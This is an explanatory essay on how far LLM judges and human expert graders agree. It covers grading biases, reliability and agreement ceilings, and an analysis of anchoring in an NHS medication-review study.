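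*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test of whether five LLM judges favor length or content. The researchers padded some answers with filler and truncated others, then had the judges compare each altered answer with its original. A judge that favors length alone should choose the longer version in both cases, while one that favors content should choose the complete answer over the truncated one but not the padded answer over the original. Claude came closest to the second pattern, slightly preferring answers without padding and choosing the complete answer in 96% of the truncation pairs. Researchers could give experts the same kinds of pairs.

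Removing the influence of length altogether can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train language models. Two methods of making reward models rely less on length lowered their accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Length evidently carries information about what people want. But accuracy here means agreement with human choices, which may themselves be biased by length.

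### Confidence and fluency

A confident tone can make a false statement sound true, and complex language can make a writer seem knowledgeable. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested both effects in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and another rated overall quality. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

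The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Complex language had no significant effect on the number of factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but that could partly be because better answers sound more confident.

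The raters were crowdworkers judging models from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers who supplied the reference labels knew the hypothesis being tested. Specialists may depend less on tone because they can recognise errors from memory. One clinician in the *MedArena* data, for example, rejected an answer because it described a feature that was not in the pathology image.

More recently, Elhassan and colleagues found that refusals and advice to seek further care explained almost none of the clinicians' choices. This suggests that clinicians don't strongly penalize caution, but such responses were too rare to explain much. The researchers also identified these responses with simple text rules, which would miss the difference between "this is" and "this may be".

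Graders can reasonably reward confidence when it matches the evidence. A cardiologist who asks whether two drugs interact is better served by a clear, correct "yes" than by three paragraphs of hedging. But a wrong answer is more dangerous when stated confidently, so a grader who rewards confidence before checking the facts will tend to make her worst mistakes on the most harmful answers.

### Source labels

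A grader who knows that an AI wrote an answer may look harder for mistakes, or forgive faults that she would criticise in a colleague's work. Whether she grades too harshly or too leniently depends on her attitude to AI. A label can also be useful evidence. If chatbots often invent references, knowing that a chatbot wrote a memo is a good reason to check its citations. The label causes bias when two answers with the same faults and merits get different grades because of it.

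A clean test of source labels would randomly assign true and false labels to the same texts. The grades of the 45 scientists can't replace this test, because the human and AI criticisms also differed in content. Schroeder and colleagues found that the words "from AI" made little difference, but their crowdworkers were accepting or rejecting suggestions, not grading finished work.

Graders may be able to tell which model wrote a response even when its label is hidden. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared responses from 18 models to the same open-ended questions. Responses from different models were often similar in content but differed widely in how they opened and closed and in whether they used headings. A grader who uses one chatbot every day might recognise its style and favour it.

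### Halo effects

Because of the halo effect, a lawyer who likes a memo's structure may grade its citations leniently, and one who dislikes the opening may find fault with everything after it. In both cases, the criteria look more closely related than they are. The effect resembles anchoring, except that the grader is influenced by their own first impression instead of a prior verdict.

Hosking and colleagues found evidence of this using answers paired with the wrong question. The mismatch makes an answer irrelevant but doesn't make its statements less true. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and internal contradictions. The instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but some may still have read "factually incorrect" as "the wrong answer to this question", which would be a misunderstanding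 rather than a halo effect.

Outside such experiments, halo effects are hard to identify because good answers are often good in several ways. In Elhassan and colleagues' study of clinicians, accuracy and harmlessness alone predicted choices with a fit of 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, and all the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups of features must overlap heavily. Accurate answers may also have tended to be clear and complete, or clinicians who liked an answer may have scored it highly on everything. Having different clinicians score different criteria would help to distinguish these explanations.

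### Severity

Two experts who differ only in severity can disagree about which answers pass. Suppose one expert scores ten answers 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and a stricter colleague gives each answer one point less. If the pass mark is 3, the first expert passes seven answers and the second passes four. They disagree about three of the ten answers even though their scores correlate perfectly.

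*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about software code, reports a similar pattern between human and LLM panels. On average, the LLM panel scored answers of under 100 words 4.85 points lower than the human panel did, and answers of 100 to 300 words 1.16 points lower, but the two panels' scores had a correlation of about 0.98 in both length groups. The larger gap for short answers shows how a difference in severity can be mixed with a reaction to length. Either the LLMs were especially hard on short answers or the people were especially lenient with them, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

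Differences in graders' severity can look like anchoring when different people grade with and without a prior verdict. If experts who saw an LLM judge's generous scores also gave high scores, the judge's scores may have influenced them, or they may have been more lenient than the blind group. Random assignment makes the second explanation unlikely in a large study, but not with three experts in each group. In *JudgmentBench*, each attorney who used a rubric on a task scored an answer from every level, so differences in severity are unlikely to explain the rubrics' weak result.

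### LitReview Arena and the agreement of LLM judges

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a shared bias in LLM judges. The researchers recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to literature reviews in their own fields. These experts compared anonymous drafts in random order and gave about 3,000 sets of verdicts on five criteria. People wrote some of the drafts, and nine AI systems wrote the rest.

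In a study by Zhao and colleagues, experts ranked the human drafts first on every criterion, and AI drafts won only 23% of the decisive overall comparisons with them. An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten overall, based on 500 comparisons.

| Criterion | Qwen and experts | Expert pairs | Qwen and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
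| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

On overall usefulness, both the experts and the judges agreed well among themselves, but Qwen agreed with the experts much less. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gave Qwen half a point whenever the experts had no preference. The evidence for a gap is weaker on some of the separate criteria. Zhao and colleagues say that experts agreed more than judges did on structure and research suggestions, but in their figures the judges agreed more. Two experts agreed on research suggestions only 56% of the time, so a judge has no stable expert view to match on that criterion.

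Zhao and colleagues think the judges share surface preferences, rewarding fluency and formatting while overlooking whether citations support the claims. Other work has found that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each doubling in the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings, after controlling for the question and the model that wrote the answer. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of long-form answers, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people. People can also favour length, but less strongly. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue systems, reports a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in LLM judges.

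Alternatively, the judges may have a different but defensible view of quality. A newcomer to a field might want a tidy summary of everything, while an established researcher might want an argument about what is missing. But the experts were researchers, and the prompt asked the judges which draft a researcher would prefer as a starting point, so even a reasonable preference for tidy summaries would not answer that question.

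Stronger judges agreed more closely with the experts. The correlation with the experts' overall ranking was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the judges examples of expert verdicts and expert-written research suggestions raised these correlations to 0.79, 0.95 and 0.98. This makes it unlikely that all LLM judges share one fixed view of quality that conflicts with the experts', but it does not prove the experts right, because the examples would also have taught the judges any bias in the experts' verdicts.

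Some of the experts may have recognised human writing and favoured it. Zhao and colleagues could test this by rewriting the human drafts in an AI system's style without changing their content. If the experts then ranked those drafts lower, they had been rewarding the human style as well as the content, whereas a higher ranking would mean that the human style had counted against the drafts.

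## The highest agreement that can be expected

The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement that an unbiased grader could be expected to reach, given the noise in the labels or outputs being compared. If an LLM judge agrees with an expert on 75% of answers, some of the other 25% may come from noise in the expert's labels. The judge could hardly do better if the ceiling is 77%, but it is getting many answers wrong if the ceiling is 95%.

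The highest agreement a grader can reach depends on what the grader has to match. A physician's score reflects her own preferences and how carefully she read that answer, so even a perfect grader will often give a different score. Averaging a panel's scores removes some of this noise and makes higher agreement possible. When the target is one run of a model, the noise is in the model's output. If a triage chatbot recommends emergency care in nine runs out of ten, a grader who always expects that recommendation will match a randomly chosen run 90% of the time, which is the best possible without seeing the run.

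### The parts of a grade

Generalizability theory gives each part of a grade its own variance:

σ²(score) = σ²(item) + σ²(grader) + σ²(item × grader) + σ²(occasion) + σ²(residual)

The item variance comes from differences between outputs that all graders perceive in the same way. The grader variance comes from differences in how severely graders score, and the item-by-grader variance comes from individual graders' reactions to particular outputs.

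Suppose the variances are 0.50 for items, 0.10 for graders, 0.20 for the item-by-grader interaction, and 0.20 for occasion and residual together, for a total of 1.00. Reliability is the share of the variance that two measurements have in common.

| Measurements compared | What they share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Two different experts | Item | 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.50 |
| One expert on two occasions | Item, severity, personal reactions | 0.80 / 1.00 = 0.80 |
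| Two panels of three experts | Item | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50/3) = 0.75 |

Panels are more reliable because averaging three scores divides everything except the item variance by three. In general, if one expert has reliability r, a panel of n experts has reliability

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.50, it takes ten experts to reach 0.91.

Having one expert regrade the same outputs is a poor substitute for a panel. However many times she regrades them, her severity and personal reactions remain, so the reliability of her average can't exceed 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.63. Two experts who each grade once reach 0.67. Some regrading is still useful, because without it researchers can't separate personal reactions from passing noise and see only their combined variance of 0.40.

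The table assumes that each output gets its own randomly chosen experts, so differences in severity act as noise. If the same two experts grade every output, those differences no longer affect the correlation between their grades, which rises to 0.50 / 0.90, or 0.56.

### The correction for attenuation

Noise in either set of scores weakens the correlation between them. The correction for attenuation, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, gives the size of the effect:

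observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A perfect grader's scores would contain only the item component, so they would have a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1 with the experts' shared view. They would correlate at √0.50 = 0.71 with one expert from the example and at √0.75 = 0.87 with the panel of three. Two experts correlate at only 0.50 because both add noise, so the agreement between them is not the highest that can be expected.

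| Grader | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with the panel of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Perfect grader | 0.71 | 0.87 |

An LLM judge that agrees with a panel of experts more closely than two experts agree with each other is not necessarily better than an expert. Suppose the judge correlates at 0.55 with a panel of three experts, while two experts correlate at 0.50 with each other. A fourth expert would have reached 0.61 against the same panel. The comparison is fair only when the judge and the expert are measured against the same target.

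Suppose instead that the judge correlates at 0.60 with single experts. Its true correlation with their shared view is then 0.60 / 0.71 = 0.85, higher than a single expert's 0.71. But "item" variance includes everything the experts' grades have in common, including any shared bias toward long answers. A judge with the same bias and less noise would score higher than individual experts on this measure without being a better judge of quality.

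A correlation above 0.71 with one expert also needs an explanation. The judge may have been trained on that expert's past grades and learned her severity and personal reactions, which would raise its ceiling to √0.80 = 0.89. Or she may have seen the judge's scores before giving her own.

### Sixteen managers and one LLM judge

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score business advice written by another model. Sixteen practising managers also rated the advice for ten scenarios, to validate the judge. Each manager gave four ratings per scenario, from 1 to 5, for how well the advice respected the constraints, whether the manager agreed with it, how well it was justified and how practical it was.

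The managers hardly agreed with one another. Across all 120 pairs of managers, the mean rank correlation was 0.158, with a range from −0.24 to 0.88. The judge's correlation with the average of all 16 managers was 0.715. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any one expert follows another.

One of the two correlations is with a single noisy manager and the other is with the average of 16, but the formulas above can make them comparable. If one manager has a reliability of 0.158, the panel's reliability is 16 × 0.158 / (1 + 15 × 0.158) = 0.75, and a perfect grader would correlate with the panel at 0.87. The study reports only the 0.158 and the 0.715 in the next table, and the other figures are calculated from them.

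| Grader | Correlation with one manager | Correlation with the average of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Another manager | 0.158 | 0.34 |
| LLM judge | 0.33 | 0.715 |
| Perfect grader | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The judge still does about twice as well as another manager, but the original comparison made it look more than four times as good. These are approximations, because the formulas apply to ordinary correlations and the study mainly used rank correlations.

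Ten scenarios are also too few for precise estimates, and the 40 ratings per manager mix differences between scenarios with differences between criteria. The managers' ratings averaged 4.58 out of 5, which left little variation for a correlation to measure. Two managers who gave almost only 4s and 5s could have a correlation near zero even if their ratings rarely differed by more than a point.

The judge was also much stricter than the managers, with an average score of 3.53, and only 57.5% of its scores fell within one point of theirs. A correlation does not measure this difference in strictness. The judge might still be useful for comparing pieces of advice, but a pass mark set by managers would not suit its scores.

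### The ceiling for yes-or-no answers

Many rubrics ask for a yes or a no, and repeated answers then give a range for the ceiling. Suppose that on one item a model gives its more common answer with probability m, which is at least 0.5. Two independent runs give the same answer with probability

s = m² + (1 − m)²

The best a grader can do is always to choose the more common answer, which matches a single run with probability m. Solving for m gives

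m = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

A study usually reports only S, the average of s over all items. The ceiling is the average of m, which depends on both S and how evenly the instability is spread across items.

The ceiling is highest when all the items are equally unstable. Plotted against s, m is a curve that flattens out as s increases, so unequal items always have a lower average m than equal items with the same S. At the other extreme, 1 − m is never larger than m, so s = m² + (1 − m)² can't exceed m² + m(1 − m), which equals m. No item's ceiling is below its self-consistency, and so

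S ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2S − 1)) / 2

An S of 0.82 is consistent with different ceilings. If the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time on every item, repeated answers match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases and the ceiling is 0.90. If 64 of 100 items always get the same answer and the other 36 are coin flips, repeated answers again match in 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of cases, but the ceiling is 0.82 because nobody can predict the coin flips.

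| S | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Narrowing this range takes many answers per item, because two can't distinguish many slightly unstable items from a few very unstable ones. When Yagubyan had an LLM judge repeat its verdicts 50 times, an average of 13.6% differed from the majority verdict, so a grader could expect to match a single verdict at most about 86% of the time.

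The same bounds apply to people if S is the agreement between two randomly chosen experts. The best grader then always gives the answer most experts would give. With more than two possible labels, the lower bound stays the same and the upper bound rises, but never above √S.

### Expert agreement on GDPval

The 71% agreement between experts in *GDPval* is often used as the target for automated graders, and *GDPval* describes its own grader's 66% as only 5 points lower. If each comparison is treated as a two-way choice, the bounds put the ceiling for an ideal grader between 71% and 82%, which is 5 to 16 points above the automated grader. Counting ties as a third possible answer would raise the upper bound slightly.

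The 71% agreement may partly reflect shared bias. The developers removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged, and they warn that experts may have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If experts recognised a model and reacted to it in the same way, their agreement would rise without their choices becoming more accurate.

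For the main results, the developers collected three outputs from each model for every task and had three experts grade each output. Using several experts reduces noise in the grading, and collecting several outputs reduces the effect of one unusually good or bad attempt, which grading a single output nine times would not do.

### Expert agreement on HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that HealthBench's developers found agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and models. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 as a grader. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

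This makes macro F1 lower than plain agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians disagreed about 22% of the time. If both used "met" equally often, they both chose it in 66% of cases and both chose "not met" in 12%. That gives an F1 of 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met", for a macro F1 of 0.69. GPT-4.1 therefore did about as well as another physician. But with 78% plain agreement between physicians, a grader who always gave the majority opinion would match a single physician 78–87% of the time.

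The comparison looks less favourable to LLM graders in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench. On 52 cases it shares with HealthBench's physician-graded data, LLM graders working in English had a balanced F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, while the physicians had 0.728 against one another.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* also splits the variance of the labels. Differences between physicians account for 2.4%, differences between rubric criteria for 15.8%, and a residual for 81.8%. The paper interprets the residual as physicians' reactions to particular cases plus passing noise. But its model has no separate term for the individual response, so the residual also contains real differences in quality between responses that physicians agree on.

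The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much variance physicians share. When labels are 0 or 1, the variance that two physicians do not share is half their disagreement rate, here about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or 61%. They share the remaining 39%, of which 16 points come from the criteria and about 23 from the responses. Physicians therefore share more than a quarter of the variance that the criteria do not explain. Since one physician's labels have a reliability of 0.39, a panel would need seven members to reach a reliability above 0.80.

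Differences in physicians' severity explain little of their disagreement. Leaving out the votes of seven physicians with unusual pass rates reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Borderline responses matter far more. Disagreement was 38.5% where fewer than half of the physicians' marks were "met", but 1.9% where nearly all were. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the same marks determine both the pass rate and the disagreement.

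Physicians might agree more if the questions were better. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01. Physicians may agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should mention this, whereas missing context leads them to make different guesses. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing it would not bring physicians close to full agreement.

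### Choosing a fair comparison

When two experts disagree, researchers often ask someone to adjudicate and treat the result as the reference standard. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, for a kappa of 0.512 and a balanced F1 of 0.756. Their F1 scores against the adjudicated labels were higher, at 0.858 and 0.898.

That improvement would appear even if the adjudicator flipped a coin, so it does not show that the adjudicator was right. When the two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no item, any decision matches one of them. If they agree on 75.6% of items, they will therefore match the final labels in (100 + 75.6) / 2 = 87.8% of cases on average, which equals the average of their actual scores, 0.858 and 0.898. An LLM judge scoring 0.80 against those labels would exceed the 0.756 agreement between the physicians but score lower than either physician. However, the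 physicians have an advantage in that comparison because their own answers helped to create the labels.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* avoids this problem by comparing each of three senior physicians with a reference built from the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides. The benchmark's LLM grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition is lenient because a smaller sample makes it easier to pass by widening the interval.

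The experts being compared should also be the kind whose judgement the study is about. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, uses agreement between two groups of physicians as a realistic reference point for its LLM judge. One group had 80 residents and 10 attending physicians, while the other had 39 attending physicians, six doctors of higher rank and no residents. If experience affected their grades, agreement between the groups would be lower than agreement within the senior group, and the judge would have an easier target.

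Different groups of raters can disagree substantially. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared experts and crowdworkers who had rated the same machine-written summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.40 and 0.80 among the experts, depending on the criterion, and around 0.5 among the crowdworkers, but never above 0.25 between the two groups. A ceiling calculated for either group would be a poor guide to how well a judge could match the other.

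### Experts who grade the same items again

Few studies ask an expert to grade the same items twice. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". The reader annotated each myth three times, five weeks to ten months apart.

| Myth | Kappa for segment boundaries | Kappa for labels |
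|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The reader had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity does not explain the changes. But the scheme did not define its labels, and those for neighbouring stages of a story were easy to confuse. In two of the myths, the reader often began the same label one step earlier or later than before. Similarly, a lawyer grading with a rubric could notice the same missing clause both times but count it against accuracy the first time and completeness the second. This would be scored as complete disagreement on both criteria in the kappa calculation.

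Three language models annotated the myths ten times each, and their kappas for labels were higher, between 0.50 and 0.85. Shvets acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because the models repeated the task almost immediately, while the reader repeated it months later. Results from a single reader of ancient myths also can't show how consistent experts usually are when they grade AI outputs.

A less interpretive task produced much more stable labels. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) asked an annotator and GPT-4o to sort 339 news articles into 17 topics a second time, without seeing their earlier labels. The annotator had brief training but was not a subject expert.

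| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| First annotator with their own earlier labels | 0.796 |
| GPT-4o with its own earlier labels | 0.934 |
| First annotator with second annotator | 0.728 |
| First annotator with GPT-4o | 0.693 |
| Second annotator with GPT-4o | 0.752 |

The first annotator disagreed with their own earlier labels almost as much as with the second annotator. The distance from perfect agreement was 0.20 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. If the second annotator was equally inconsistent, about three quarters of the disagreement between the two would have remained even if they had held identical views, compared with only 40% in the worked example with variances. Clearer topic definitions might help more here than finding annotators with similar opinions, because even one person could not apply the existing definitions consistently.

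GPT-4o agreed with the second annotator slightly more than the first annotator did, but less with the first. These results don't show whether GPT-4o was a better annotator than a person, because all three comparisons are well within the range that noise in the human labels could produce.

The two annotators who rated texts for subjectivity a second time in Gailit and colleagues' study were less consistent, but the researchers had chosen most of those texts because the first ratings differed.

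### LLM judges that grade the same items again

Running an LLM judge several times is cheap, so its self-consistency is easier to measure. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models as judges, three times each, with the same prompts and settings. In one task, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. In the other, from the MT-Bench benchmark, they chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie.

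| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. If its alpha of 0.56 is a fair estimate of its reliability, noise alone would limit the correlation between one of its runs and a perfectly reliable panel to √0.56, or about 0.75. Poor judgement would therefore not explain the whole shortfall from perfect correlation.

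Combining runs recovers some of the loss. The next table shows accuracy on the summaries, measured against human labels and averaged over the two possible answers.

| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Random sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off random sampling makes a model give the same verdict every time, but it did not make the verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that it reduces performance. The scores were 1.4 to 3.0 points lower than with the majority vote, but at most 0.7 points lower than with a single ordinary run, which is about as much as the results varied from run to run.

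These were open models from 2025 or earlier, and the table suggests that newer models are more consistent. The task matters at least as much as the model's age. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was far more consistent when sorting news articles than these three models were on either of their tasks, and the 2026 models that labelled the myths still changed many of their labels.

Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend also measuring people's self-consistency, which they suggest sets an upper bound on the self-consistency to expect from LLM judges. But on the news articles, GPT-4o repeated its labels more reliably than the annotator did. A person's inconsistency limits how closely a judge can match that person's labels without limiting the judge's own consistency.

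### Consistent but wrong

A judge can be perfectly self-consistent and still useless, for example by giving every answer 7 out of 10. Repeated grades by the same judge also share its severity and its reactions to particular items, which raise its self-consistency just as real differences in quality do. This is why the expert in the worked example had a reliability of 0.80 with herself but 0.50 with others.

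In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times with the same rubric. Nine people also scored the answers without seeing the models' scores.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
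| Average difference from the human score | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Noise in the human scores can't explain the low correlations. The nine people's scores correlated at 0.967 on average, and their combined score had a reliability of 0.996. A perfect grader could therefore have reached a correlation of almost 1, and correcting for attenuation would barely change the models' correlations. Llama was more consistent than the other model but less accurate.

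The nine people agreed very closely for a 100-point scale, and much more closely than people did in the other studies of open-ended answers. One reason may be that the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, which probably made many obvious mistakes. That would make the task easy for people and the two judges' failure more striking. But it also means the results may not apply to larger judges or to answers from a modern system.

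Experts can also be consistently wrong. A cardiologist who learned an outdated maximum dose will mark the correct dose as dangerous every time she sees it. Unlike Tiwari's models, an expert who regrades an answer on the same afternoon may remember her first grade and stay close to it, so anchoring alone can raise her self-consistency. A gap of several months makes this less likely, but her standards may change in that time.

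## Repeated model runs as a measure of anchoring

If an expert grades an AI system's outputs only after seeing its verdicts, researchers have no blind grades for comparison, but they can still run the system again on the same cases. If the system often changes its verdict and the expert nearly always agrees with the verdict shown, the expert may be following the system. In December 2025, a team testing an AI medication reviewer on primary care records from the UK's National Health Service used this idea to estimate how much anchoring had inflated its results.

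### The NHS medication study

The team chose 300 patients, in three groups of 100, from the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. Patients in the first group had triggered a prescribing safety indicator, a rule that detects a known type of prescribing error, such as prescribing methotrexate without folic acid. Patients in the second had triggered no indicator but had similarly complex records. The third was a random sample of patients who had triggered no indicator. The team excluded 23 patients for poor or insufficient data, leaving 277.

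The system ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It read each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital episodes in date order. It then listed any clinical issues with the evidence for each, gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the patient needed an intervention, and proposed a specific action, such as stopping a named drug.

One expert clinician reviewed every patient. The first screen showed only the patient's record, and the clinician decided whether it contained enough information to judge the need for an intervention. The second screen showed the record beside the system's analysis. The clinician marked each issue as correct or incorrect, noted any the system had missed, and assessed the proposed action. The clinician may have formed an opinion on the first screen, but the team did not ask for it before showing the analysis, so this was confirm-or-correct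 review.

| | System flagged the patient | System did not flag the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: intervention needed | 206 | 0 | 206 |
| Clinician: no intervention needed | 12 | 59 | 71 |
| Total | 218 | 59 | 277 |

The clinician agreed with the system's verdict on 265 of the 277 patients (95.7%), but agreement on the details was much lower. Of the 206 patients who needed an intervention, the system identified all the issues correctly for 121, and proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those 121. It also correctly judged that 59 other patients needed no intervention, so its output was completely right for 130 patients (46.9%).

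Most of the system's 178 failures concerned context, and only 25 were factual. In one non-factual failure, the system recommended stopping one of a woman's two ramipril prescriptions as a duplicate, although she needed both tablets to make up her 3.75 mg dose.

Anchoring could have affected the yes-or-no verdicts, even though a clinician who finds fault with more than half of a system's outputs is not simply deferring to it. The team warned that anchoring had probably inflated agreement. It gave up blind grading to review more patients, because only clinicians who already had access to the data could take part, and that access ended less than a month after the system was finalised.

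### The team's estimate

The team ran the system 10 times per patient to see how often its verdict changed. The system repeated its initial verdict 96.4% of the time when it had flagged the patient, but only 62.9% of the time when it had not.

The team multiplied these rates by the clinician's totals:

206 × 0.964 = 198.6 patients correctly flagged

71 × 0.629 = 44.7 patients correctly left unflagged

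The sum is 243.3 patients, or 87.8% of 277, which the team called the self-consistency ceiling. Observed agreement was 95.7%, and the team described the 7.9 percentage point difference as the minimum anchoring effect.

The reasoning seems to be that a clinician who has not seen the system's output cannot agree with it more often than another run of the system does. Any agreement above that level would have to come from the clinician following the system. The excess would be a minimum estimate of anchoring, because such a clinician would also disagree with the system for other reasons, such as its mistakes.

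This argument assumes that the system's agreement with itself limits how often an independent clinician can agree with it. It also assumes that the repeated runs used the same settings and that their rates apply to the same patients. Finally, it assumes that each patient has one correct verdict and that nothing in the system's output could give the clinician a good reason to change their mind.

The calculation also contains a slip. The 96.4% and 62.9% describe patients grouped by the system's initial verdict, but the team applied them to patients grouped by the clinician's verdict. The system flagged 218 patients and left 59 unflagged, so the expected number of matching verdicts is

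218 × 0.964 + 59 × 0.629 = 247.3

or 89.3% of patients. This reduces the difference from 7.9 to 6.4 points.

### Self-agreement is not an upper bound

In the previous section's example, two runs of a model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time agreed in only 82% of cases. If the usual answer is always correct, a clinician who always knows the correct answer will agree with 90% of runs. The 8-point difference is about the same as the team's estimate, even though the clinician is not anchored.

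Something similar can happen with people. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed agreement between annotators as an approximate upper limit for automated classifiers. In one of its datasets, annotators agreed with one another more than with their own earlier labels, which the study attributes to a large number of poor annotations.

Research on image classifiers shows when self-agreement is a good guide to accuracy. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) point out that two classifiers with the same error rate can disagree at any rate from zero to twice that error rate. But in their experiments, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the runs taken together are calibrated. For the medication system, calibration would mean that among patients flagged in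 70% of runs, 70% needed an intervention.

If the medication system was calibrated, a clinician who was always right would agree with about 89.3% of its verdicts, and the corrected ceiling would be a good prediction. But the team did not test the system's calibration. Jiang and colleagues also studied separately trained image-recognition networks, which are very different from one language model repeating a medication review.

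Without calibration, the bounds for yes-or-no answers from the previous section apply. With a self-agreement of 89.3%, the ceiling lies between 89.3% and

(1 + √(2 × 0.893 − 1)) / 2 = 94.3%

The clinician's 95.7% is 6.4 points above the lowest possible ceiling but only 1.4 points above the highest. With 277 patients and verdicts this unstable, the standard error of the agreement rate is also about 1.4 points, so chance could easily produce the smaller difference. The guaranteed minimum effect of anchoring is therefore close to zero.

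The team had 10 runs for each patient, so it could have narrowed the range with two estimates. The first is the share of runs that gave each patient's more common verdict, averaged over patients. It is slightly too high, because even when both verdicts are equally likely for a patient, the more common one will appear in about 62% of 10 runs on average. The second estimate uses nine runs to choose the more common verdict and checks it against the tenth, and it is slightly too low. The true ceiling should lie between the two, apart from sampling error.

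### The patients in the repeated runs

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* defines repeatability as agreement between a model's outputs under identical conditions, and reproducibility as agreement under specified different conditions. The team's argument depends on repeatability. If the prompt had changed between the reviewed run and the later ones, for example, some verdicts would have changed because of the new prompt rather than by chance.

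If runs differ only by chance, about as many patients should lose their flag as gain one. The initial run flagged 218 of the 277 patients. At the published rates, 7.8 of those patients (218 × 0.036) would lose their flag in a later run, while 21.9 of the other 59 (59 × 0.371) would gain one. Either the later runs flagged more patients than the initial one, or the rates came from a different mix of patients.

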